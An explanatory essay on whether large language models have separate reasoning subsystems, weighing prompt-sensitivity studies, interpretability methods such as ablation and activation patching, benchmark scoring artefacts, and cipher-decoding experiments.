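# Do large language models contain separate subsystems for different kinds of reasoning, or is the appearance an artefact of prompting?

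## What does it mean to say a model has separate reasoning subsystems?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that continues text. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. Rewording or reformatting a prompt can change a model's answers or accuracy even when the meaning stays the same, so a model can solve a problem under one wording and fail it under another. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. Some people infer from it that the model has several distinct reasoning abilities, each with its own machinery, and that a prompt switches one of them on or leaves it off. Whether they are right depends on what happens inside the model and on what "distinct" means, which people on both sides often don't define.

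In the best-known case, Kojima, Gu and colleagues gave arithmetic word problems to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). When they asked for the answer straight away, the model got 17.7% right on the MultiArith test and 10.4% on GSM8K. When they put the words "Let's think step by step" where the answer would begin, the model wrote out some working first, and the scores rose to 78.7% and 40.7%. The same phrase raised the MultiArith score of Google's PaLM from 25.5% to 66.1%.

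Earlier researchers had got similar gains by showing a model worked examples, but those examples might have taught it the method. Kojima and colleagues removed the examples and found that one fixed phrase, which contained no arithmetic, still raised scores on arithmetic, puzzles about flipped coins and shuffled objects, and joining the last letters of names. They concluded that the model already had the skill, since the prompt had not supplied it, and wrote of "untapped and understudied" capabilities. An ability that a trained model has but shows only under some prompts or interventions is commonly called a latent capability. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) makes the broader claim that nearly every major capability credited to language models was "first unlocked through prompting".

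Telling a model to "think step by step" now adds little for reasoning models, which developers already train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning) before they answer. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested the instruction on 198 PhD-level science questions. It raised scores by about 3% for OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and lowered them by 3.3% for Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. Prompt wording can still affect accuracy, though. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, for the opposites of the same words in several ways, and the model's accuracy differed by as much as a factor of four.

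### What a language model computes

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, each list has 4,096 entries. The lists pass through a series of layers, 36 in Qwen3-8B, and each layer adds a number to every entry. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

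A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. Its weights, which training sets, stay the same from one prompt to the next. A prompt therefore affects what the model does only through its activations, so a claim that prompts "switch on" a part of the model must be a claim about activations.

Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network. The heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. When a model completes "The capital city of Japan is", heads bring information about "capital city" and "Japan" to the position where the model predicts the answer. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, each with a single activation value at each position.

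The feature a researcher is looking for is often spread across many neurons. It may be represented by a direction, which is a weighted combination of a layer's activations, or by a subspace, which is a set of such directions. Each neuron can contribute to many directions, so two abilities can use different directions while sharing all their neurons.

Reading activations shows what information is present, but not whether the model uses it, so researchers interfere. Ablation means removing or overwriting part of the activations to see which abilities suffer. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, ablate a subspace like this:

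h → μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, μ is its average over neutral text, I is the identity matrix, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The term UUᵀ(h − μ) is the part of h − μ that lies in the subspace. The formula deletes that part, so the activations take their average value in those directions whatever the prompt. This ablation tests whether an ability needs the subspace. Replacing I − UUᵀ with UUᵀ keeps only the part in the subspace, which tests whether the ability needs anything else from that layer.

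In activation patching, the researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another. Yang and colleagues recorded the average output of certain heads on prompts such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:" and copied it into the bare prompt "Japan:", which doesn't indicate that the answer should be a capital city. Accuracy rose, so the copied activations must have carried information about the task. A circuit is a small part of a model that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when everything else is ablated. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to make some behaviour more or less likely.

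### Three readings of the same observation

Prompts might select among separate subsystems. The best behavioural support for this selection reading comes from a table in which Kojima and colleagues compare 16 phrases on MultiArith. The nine that encouraged reasoning scored between 45.7% and 78.7%. The seven that were irrelevant or misleading, such as "Abrakadabra!" and "Don't think. Just feel.", scored between 9.3% and 18.8%, roughly the model's score with no phrase or worse. No phrase scored in between, as we would expect if some phrases switched on a subsystem and others didn't. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models, and found large benefits from step-by-step prompting mainly in mathematics and logic. That would follow if the prompt turned on a part specialised for such problems, but also if these were simply the problems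 where it helps to write down intermediate results. There is also evidence from inside models. Yang and colleagues, who favour a different account, cite earlier work in which mostly distinct sets of attention heads represented a task depending on whether the prompt described it or gave examples.

But accuracy varied by up to 33 points across the nine inviting phrases. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, and adding "step by step" raised that by 21 points. This looks more like a graded effect than a switch between subsystems. The averages would also look graded if a phrase triggered a switch on some problems and not on others, so accuracy figures alone cannot settle which explanation is right.

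On the shared-machinery reading, every prompt for a task engages the same components, some prompts more strongly than others. Yang and colleagues looked for attention heads whose output, translated into the model's vocabulary, names the task, such as "opposite" or "reverse" when the task is to give antonyms. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or showed examples. When a prompt failed, fewer of the heads were active and their output was weaker. When the researchers amplified that output, the model answered some of the failed prompts correctly.

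A prompt can also fail because it states the task badly. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered with a country, America, when the researchers wanted the manufacturer, Dodge. The prompt was ambiguous because North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and the country it comes from. The heads for the unintended task were more active than under a clear prompt, and the wrong answer was not due to a missing ability. However, this evidence comes mostly from one-word tasks, and the heads for a task account for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Other mechanisms may therefore also contribute, including ones that are not shared across prompts.

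According to the measurement reading, much of the variation in scores comes from how models are tested rather than from their abilities. To produce a score, someone has to extract an answer from the model's text, mark it, and average over some number of attempts, and each step can create a difference. In the 2022 results, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, when answering directly and 54.8% when answering step by step. Guessing should give about 50%, so the low direct score suggests a problem with the measurement. When Kojima and colleagues requested the final answer with a different phrase, "The answer is", direct answers scored 54.3% and step-by-step answers 52.3%, so the gain disappeared.

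| Test | Gain from "step by step", answer phrase fitted to the format | Gain with "The answer is" |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | +42.1 points | −2.0 points |
| Coin flips | +78.6 points | +34.0 points |
| MultiArith | +61.0 points | +56.6 points |

So the wording of the answer request accounts for all of the gain on one test, more than half on another, and very little on MultiArith, the test that made the phrase famous. Whether a prompt "unlocked" anything can also depend on how performance is measured. When Meincke and colleagues put each question to Gemini 2.0 Flash 25 times, step-by-step prompting raised the model's average score by 13.5% but significantly lowered the share of questions it got right every time.

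All three readings could be true for different tasks, or even for different portions of one gain. Only the selection reading requires the parts to be separate, and "separate" can mean several things.

### How separate is separate?

For centuries, psychology explained the mind by its faculties, such as memory, will and judgment. Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, points out that "faculty" meant both a capacity, such as being able to make judgments, and the underlying structure that makes the capacity possible. Critics complained that explaining the capacity to reason by a faculty of reason only redescribes what needed explaining. The same complaint applies to claims about a model's "reasoning module" when the only evidence for the module is that the model sometimes reasons well.

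At least five senses of "separate" are in play, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Sense | What has to be true | What the two abilities may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Different behaviour | The model succeeds at one task, or under one prompt, and fails at another | Everything inside the model |
| Different causal dependence | Damage to some part impairs one ability and largely spares the other | Most of the remaining machinery |
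| Different subspaces | The abilities depend on different directions in a layer's activations | The neurons and heads that produce those directions |
| Different neurons | The abilities depend on different individual units | Attention heads, and the stream of activations that all layers use |
| Sealed-off modules | Each subsystem draws only on its inputs and its own store of information | Only what passes in and out |

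Causal dependence is the sense neurologists use when brain damage leaves a patient unable to recognise faces but otherwise normal. One such case is weak evidence, since the lost ability may be the more fragile one. A double dissociation is stronger evidence, because damage to one part impairs task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to another part does the reverse. Even then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains, an ability that damage can remove selectively need not have its own dedicated circuitry, because one piece of circuitry can serve several functions. A clear example in language models is a head that Yang and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its output reads as "cities" when the task is to name a capital and as "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. Both tasks use this head, but its output points in a different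 direction for each.

The strictest sense of a separate subsystem comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. It lists nine marks of a module, including speed, automatic operation and a restricted subject matter, and a system counts as modular if it has most of them to an interesting degree. The mark that matters most is encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, compares such a module to a special-purpose computer with "a proprietary database". His evidence was that illusions persist. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines with arrowheads at their ends look unequal even to someone who has just measured them.

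Fodor argued that perception and language depend on encapsulated modules, which cannot draw on everything a person knows. He denied that thinking works this way, because anything a person knows may turn out to bear on a problem. Later writers who claimed that there are modules for reasoning used the word more loosely, usually to mean a part with a specialised function. Fodor's standard would be even harder to meet in a language model, because every layer takes in the same stream of activations that the earlier layers have written to. The design doesn't isolate any part's information, so any encapsulation would have to come from training.

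A model can have separate subsystems in a weaker sense but not in a stronger one. Kean and Boix-Adsera asked Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-4-12B to judge short arguments. For example, given that a desk is pink and that "If the desk is cool, then it is pink", the models had to judge whether the desk must be cool (it need not be). In a middle layer of each model, they found a subspace of two directions in Qwen and one in Gemma. Ablating it cut accuracy from 99% to 51%, which is chance, but barely affected factual knowledge, working memory or multiplication. The models therefore show different causal dependence, located in an identifiable subspace. However, the subspace is not dedicated to the one-step inferences used to find it, since ablating it also disrupted performance on a test of multi-step deduction. The result also does not show that logic has dedicated neurons, because neurons that serve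 other tasks may write into the same directions.

Prompt effects are evidence of separate subsystems only if the model's answers causally depend on different parts of the model for different prompts, as well as for different tasks. Different behaviour is not enough, because all three readings predict it. Fodor's sense is stronger than necessary, because a part can be switchable without being sealed off. It matters little whether the part consists of neurons or directions. The syllogism result separates logic from multiplication under a fixed instruction, but a model with that division could still use the same parts for every wording of a logic problem. If "Let's think step by step" switches on a separate subsystem, the step-by-step answers must rely on some part of the model that the direct answers do not. Removing that part would lower accuracy on MultiArith with the phrase from 78.7% to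 near 17.7%, but the model would still solve the problems it could already answer directly.

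## How much of the difference between prompts is an artefact of measurement?

Early measurements of prompt sensitivity suggested that punctuation alone could decide whether a model passed a test. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the separators, spacing, capitals and list numbering in prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, while keeping the instruction and worked examples the same. With ten formats per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B it reached 76 points. In one task, which asks what kind of stereotype a passage contains, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

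Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions instead. They collected about 5,000 paraphrases, checked them by hand and ran 20 models on 39 tasks. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of Google's Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On another task, a model called T0pp fell from first place to ninth when the instruction changed. These results were already hard to explain on the selection reading, because one synonym would have to switch an ability off in one model and on in another of the same family.

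Both groups scored answers mechanically. Sclar and colleagues mostly used probability ranking, which takes the permitted answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, without having the model write anything. They also tried exact prefix matching, which checks whether the model's text begins with the expected answer. The results still depended on which method they used. A single small format change moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases under prefix matching, but in 11% under probability ranking.

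### Replacing the scorer

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked whether sensitivity to prompts came from the models or from the scoring. They tested four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three closed ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instruction, the layout and the way the prompt asked for a reply. They scored the replies with each benchmark's usual mechanical method, where one existed. They also used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, giving it the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and asking whether the reply matched the reference.

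A correct answer can lose marks very easily. NarrativeQA asks questions about novels and film scripts, and its usual score measures word overlap. Suppose the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". Each has two words, and they share only "years". Half of the model's words appear in the reference (precision) and half of the reference's words appear in the reply (recall), so the combined score, F1, is

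F1 = 2 × (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 0.5

If another template led the model to write "He was in prison for fifty years", precision would drop to 1/7 and F1 to 0.22. A template that produced "50 years" would get an F1 of 1. All three replies state the same fact. Exact string matching, which Mizrahi and colleagues used for their BIG-bench tasks, would score them 0, 0 and 1.

Likelihood scoring has a different weakness. One of the 12 templates includes the instruction to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that follows this instruction starts with "I". Some scorers compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply, where the instruction rules out all four. Their ranking may have little to do with the letter the model would write after "I have chosen option".

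On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% under likelihood scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge graded the answers, the mean was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points. Hua and colleagues also measured how well the templates agreed on the models' ranking, using a correlation that is 1 when two templates rank the models identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

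| Benchmark | Mechanical scoring | Rank correlation, mechanical | Rank correlation, judge | Same verdict under all 12 templates (human raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Likelihood | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Likelihood | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Likelihood | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | Word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | Symbolic matching | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
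| SimpleQA | None available | – | 0.81 | 88% |

The correlations in the three likelihood rows cover only the four open models. With so few models, swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so small differences in ranking can change these figures a lot. Even so, the improvement is large. MATH shows that a mechanical scorer can do as well as a judge. Its matcher uses algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal, so a model doesn't lose marks for writing the right answer in another form.

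The judge also reduced the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.141 to 0.018. That model is closely related to the ones Sclar and colleagues tested. Much of the sensitivity in those early experiments was therefore probably an artefact too, although Hua and colleagues did not rescore them. Likelihood scoring also distorts results in larger models. When *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored each answer option by its best paraphrase instead of its original wording, the gap between English and Spanish versions of the same tests narrowed in open models of 70 to 120 billion parameters.

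Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that equivalent prompts still produce different next-token probabilities in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Likelihood scoring can detect such a difference even when it is too small to change what the model writes.

One objection is that the judge is itself a language model with a prompt, so its verdicts may also depend on the prompt's wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers who replace a matcher with a judge should measure this sensitivity. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small test in which GPT-4.1-mini, asked to choose between responses, preferred the same one under two equivalent judging prompts on only seven of ten questions. But choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking a reply against a known answer. To test the judge on this easier task, Hua and colleagues hired three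 students to mark 600 answers per benchmark. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's overall (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was weakest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, where the students also disagreed with each other.

### Steady averages, unsteady answers

For 73% of questions, the human raters judged the answers from all 12 templates to be either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues count this as evidence of stability, but on the other 27% the choice of template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this happened on 48% of questions. Rater error doesn't explain the GPQA figure, because the raters agreed well there.

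Average accuracy can stay steady across templates even when individual answers change. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy barely moved between templates, yet its answers to 14% of the sampled questions changed. If it got each of those questions wrong under just one of the twelve templates, and the errors were spread evenly, accuracy would drop by about 1.2 points under every template and so would be the same for all of them.

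Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate the two effects with a standard decomposition. Let Y be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't. Then

Var(Y) = Var(mean of Y for each question) + Mean(variance of Y within each question)

The first term is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second is large when the model answers the same question correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under another. For example, if a test has two questions and the model solves only question 1 under prompt A and only question 2 under prompt B, it scores 50% with either prompt. Comparing the averages would therefore show no sensitivity to the prompt, even though all of the variance (0.25) comes from the prompts.

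In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-4.1, on paraphrased questions. They filtered the paraphrases with two automatic checks of meaning, treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer, and had each model answer deterministically so that random sampling could not change the answers. Average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 points, but for some combinations of model and benchmark, up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by half a point when the researchers took its most frequent verdict across paraphrases, but that verdict differed from the original one on 16% of questions.

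These rates somewhat overstate how often correctness changes. On the factual tests, Faghih and colleagues also count a switch between a wrong answer and declining to answer as a mismatch. Such switches must account for part of GPT-3.5's 22% mismatch on SimpleQA, because the model got only about 9% of those questions right in the first place.

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) report even larger effects from smaller edits. They took 677 problems from GSM8K and changed either the characters' names or how the numbers were written, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip whenever a model solved the original and failed the altered version.

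| Model | All flips | Names changed | Number format changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

Some of the flips in the number-format column may be scoring errors. Han and colleagues read the answer after a marker that the prompt told the models to write. A model that has just read "5 dollars" may be more likely to end with "18 dollars", and a strict matcher could then reject a correct answer. The flip rate for Qwen2.5-7B also implies that it solved at most 60.4% of the problems with reformatted numbers. Faghih and colleagues, who normalised the numbers, found that the Qwen2.5 model of the same size averaged 84.8% on GSM8K across the original wordings and the paraphrases. The rewritings differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large enough to suggest a scoring problem. Changing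 a name shouldn't affect how a model formats its answer, so the flip rates of 18% to 27% in the name column are more credible. Those rates still don't measure the loss of accuracy, because Han and colleagues counted only changes from right to wrong, and some problems probably changed from wrong to right.

The rewordings themselves can also be faulty. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, tested nine models on restatements of 103 theorems and audited any restatement that most models failed after passing the original. In one category, 47% of the 15 restatements they audited turned out not to mean the same thing. Removing four bad paraphrases from an earlier benchmark, MathCheck, moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. The mistake is easy to make. Their own introduction treats "√x > 0 for every real number x" as equivalent to 0 ≤ √x, although the strict version fails at x = 0. (It is probably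 a misprint, since they write ≥ elsewhere.)

Thomas and Thomas then looked only at the 43 theorems that every model judged correctly in the original form. At least one rewording still changed DeepSeek V3's verdict on 4.7% of them and Claude Haiku 4.5's on 41.9%. Each theorem had about six rewordings, so these percentages are the chance of failing at least once, not the failure rate for a single prompt. But restricting the comparison to these theorems does rule out the explanation that Haiku found them harder in their original form.

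The clearest case that scoring cannot explain comes from changing the numbers in a puzzle rather than its wording. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, asked how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is a sister too. Changing N and M doesn't affect the puzzle's structure or difficulty, yet over 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 was right almost every time on one and almost never on another. Its average across versions and prompts was 48%, far from its score on either of those two. The pattern was the same under three kinds of prompt, including one that told the model to think carefully. Each answer is a single whole number, so a matcher is unlikely to mark it incorrectly.

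They also tested the component skills by asking different questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has. Models that failed the original problem mostly solved these, and the large swings in accuracy disappeared. So the models could read the numbers, follow the family relations and add.

Reasoning models did better, but many were still unstable. On a version of the problem about friends instead of siblings, accuracy varied widely with the numbers used for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and for several 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8% on this version, compared with 97.3% on MATH-500, a much harder test. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly, though Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that similar problems had been in the models' training data. These results show that a model can have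 every component skill and still fail to combine them reliably, for reasons unrelated to scoring. They aren't strictly evidence of prompt sensitivity, because the problem itself changes slightly.

### Newer models

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They distinguished paraphrases from cruder changes such as typos and stray quotation marks. The figures are the drop in accuracy under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

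| Model | Paraphrases | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 points | 6.5 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 points | 9.3 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.9 points | 7.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 points | 9.4 points |

Every model except GPT-5 lost little or nothing to paraphrases. Typos did more damage, but they make the input harder to read, so they are weak evidence about the effect of rewording. Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in most open models, and more than a quarter in the commercial ones, to changes in the prompt. Those changes include typos and padding as well as paraphrases. The figures are also upper bounds, because they ran each prompt once and could not separate its effect from random variation between runs.

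GPT-5's unusual result may come from the setting that limits its reasoning. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts: a bare question, a detailed method with an expert persona, and an instruction to reply with one letter. With its reasoning on, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0%. No model's score on these questions differed significantly between prompts.

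When a model scores this high under two prompts, only a small share of its answers can change between right and wrong. If GPT-5 misses 1.2% of questions under one prompt and 1.4% under another, its correctness can differ on at most 2.6% of them. The possible range is much wider for the smallest model in the study, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It scored 56.7% and 57.9% under two of the prompts, so its correctness could have differed on anywhere from 1.2% to 85.4% of the questions.

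There is evidence that wording still affects the newest models' output, but not that it affects correctness. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent a creature from another planet and scored how unusual the result was. Across the original wording and five alternatives, the mean score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.13 to 5.07 for GPT-6 Astra. The task has no right answer and each alternative wording had ten responses, so we can't infer from these differences whether a reasoning ability appeared or disappeared.

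### What remains to explain

Most of the large swings in average accuracy were probably artefacts of measurement. With sound scoring and faithful paraphrases, the average usually moves by no more than about five points, and by less than one for the strongest models on tests where they get nearly everything right. The remaining differences are mostly changes in the results on individual questions. In Hua and colleagues' human-marked sample, results changed on 27% of questions across 12 templates. The share is higher when the questions are hard, and at most a few per cent when accuracy is close to 100%.

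This remainder fits poorly with the idea that a paraphrase switches a whole subsystem on or off. Losing a subsystem should make many problems fail together and lower the average, but the observed changes are scattered and largely cancel out. Shared machinery explains this pattern more naturally, because a rewording that engages the same components slightly more or less strongly should mainly affect questions on which the model was already close to choosing another answer. That would also explain why Gemma-2 was inconsistent on 48% of the GPQA questions but only 14% of those from ARC-Challenge. However, a switch that responded to particular combinations of prompt and problem could produce the same scatter, and correctness scores cannot distinguish the two explanations.

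These measurement effects don't explain away the gain from "Let's think step by step" on MultiArith, which barely shrank when Kojima and colleagues changed how they requested the answer. The phrase makes the model write out its working, so it changes the model's computation as well as the prompt's wording.

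## Do uneven strengths and failures point to separate abilities?

People also infer separate abilities from the kinds of task a model passes and fails, but this inference is justified only if a single mechanism would have done about equally well on those tasks. For example, a model that explains long multiplication well but gets the products wrong may not have one part for explaining and another, worse part for calculating. Two tasks that look equally hard to a person can differ greatly in difficulty for a language model, because one may be much rarer in the training text or need much more computation.

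### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Decoding moves each letter back by the same number of places, so a person who can decode a shift of 13 can presumably decode a shift of 12. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the same sentence encoded with each of these two shifts and told it how far to move the letters.

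| Shift | Encoded sentence | GPT-4's decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Jryy, vg jnf abg rknpgyl cynaarq sebz gur ortvaavat. | Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning. (correct) |
| 12 | Iqxx, uf ime zaf qjmofxk bxmzzqp rday ftq nqsuzzuzs. | Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet. (wrong) |

A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common as a shift of 12 in internet text, because people on forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. In the journal version of this work, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested five models on all 25 shifts. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. At a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of messages that were probable English, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but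 only 13% of improbable ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

Someone who saw only the results by shift might suppose that GPT-4 had decoders for three shifts and none for the rest. The explanation that McCoy and colleagues give needs only one mechanism, next-word prediction. By Bayes' rule, the most probable decoding is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

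The first factor measures how well a decoding fits the encoded text, and the second measures how likely the decoding is as text in its own right. For an exact decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second cannot change the answer. A trained model only estimates the first factor, and its estimate is rougher for a shift it has rarely seen. The second factor can then bias the answer towards familiar text.

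In one hidden sentence, some names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose that, before considering the cipher, "changed" is 50 times as likely as "chanted" in that sentence. If the model's reading of the cipher favours "chanted" by 1,000 to 1, "chanted" is still 20 times as likely overall. If the reading favours it by only 10 to 1, "changed" is 5 times as likely. When the reading provides almost no evidence, we would expect the model to write text that is common in any context, and GPT-4 did answer one message with a shift of 10 with "To be or not to be".

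A small difference in accuracy per letter can also look like the difference between having an ability and lacking it. The sentence in the table has 42 letters. If a model got each letter right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would decode the whole sentence 66% of the time (0.99⁴²). At 90% per letter, it would do so 1.2% of the time. GPT-4's errors weren't independent, but the arithmetic shows why whole-answer accuracy exaggerates the contrast between a common task and a rare one.

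The evidence on shifts is a correlation, since McCoy and colleagues couldn't change GPT-4's training data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment that controlled the training data by inserting examples of chosen tasks at fixed frequencies while training models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. Task frequency and model size were therefore enough to produce uneven skills, without anyone designing a separate part for each task.

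In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode seven-letter words step by step, one letter at a time. Average accuracy rose to 32%, from zero on most shifts. Accuracy still varied from 26% to 70% depending on the probability of the answer. It generally fell as the shift grew, then rose again between 20 and 25, where it is quicker to move letters forward than back. A shift of 13 needs the most steps, yet accuracy spiked there. An equation with terms for the probability of the text, the frequency of the shift and the number of steps followed GPT-4's overall pattern.

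None of those terms refers to a subsystem, but the fit doesn't rule subsystems out. GPT-4 might have stored letter pairs for a shift of 13 in one place and a general method of counting through the alphabet in another, which would produce the same spike. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the results as a mixture of memorisation and error-prone reasoning. They also found that GPT-4 was nearly perfect at the same task with numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic but didn't apply it reliably to letters. A supporter of the selection reading could say that letters didn't activate the arithmetic, but errors in converting between letters and their positions in the alphabet would have the same effect.

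Newer models have replaced GPT-4, but the pattern persisted in o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It did about as well with a shift of 12 as with 13 on the most probable messages, but the gap between the two shifts reappeared on less probable ones. A similar comparison used acronyms made from the first letters of words, which are common, and from the second letters, which are rare. The model scored 100% on the common kind and 99.9% on the rare kind, but it wrote a much longer hidden chain of thought for the rare kind, where older models had seemed to lack the ability.

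*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested the slightly newer o3-mini on all 25 shifts. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini decoded 98.4% of probable seven-letter words, against 79.5% for GPT-4o. When the prompt asked for a strategy first, o3-mini's score fell to 24.6%, which Chen and colleagues blame on badly formatted answers. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests much harder code-breaking, agents built on five frontier models solved between 65% and 86% of the first tier of tasks.

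### Explaining a procedure and carrying it out

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that language models have separate pathways for describing procedures and for executing them, and calls the result "computational split-brain syndrome". When Zhang asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, it answered that 9.11 is larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. When asked how to compare decimals, the same model described the method correctly and worked through the same two numbers as an example, with the right result.

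Zhang first claims that a model represents a number by averaging over all the contexts in which it appears. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-chat continued "9.11 is a" with words like "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". Zhang then argues that the feed-forward networks cannot do exact arithmetic, so training fills them with memorised patterns instead. Finally, Zhang argues that next-word prediction rewards good descriptions and good calculations separately, and that nothing in it makes the descriptions guide the calculations.

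To test the last step, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an instruction ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts..."), a bare calculation ("56 × 76 = 4256"), and a story about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days. LLaMA-2-7B-chat's activations for the instructions clustered well apart from those for the calculations and stories, which were closer together.

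This is weak evidence for separate pathways. The three forms differ in vocabulary and style, and a language model has to represent such differences to predict the next word. Recipes and shopping lists would probably form separate clusters too. The calculation and the story also both contain the product, 4256, which may be enough to make their activations similar. Above all, the experiment only measures activations and doesn't test whether disabling the region for instructions would leave calculation intact, or the reverse.

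Zhang's first two steps would explain the errors without the third. If poor number representations and limited networks make exact arithmetic impossible, models will calculate badly however their pathways are arranged. The third step, separate pathways, is needed only to explain why knowing the method doesn't help.

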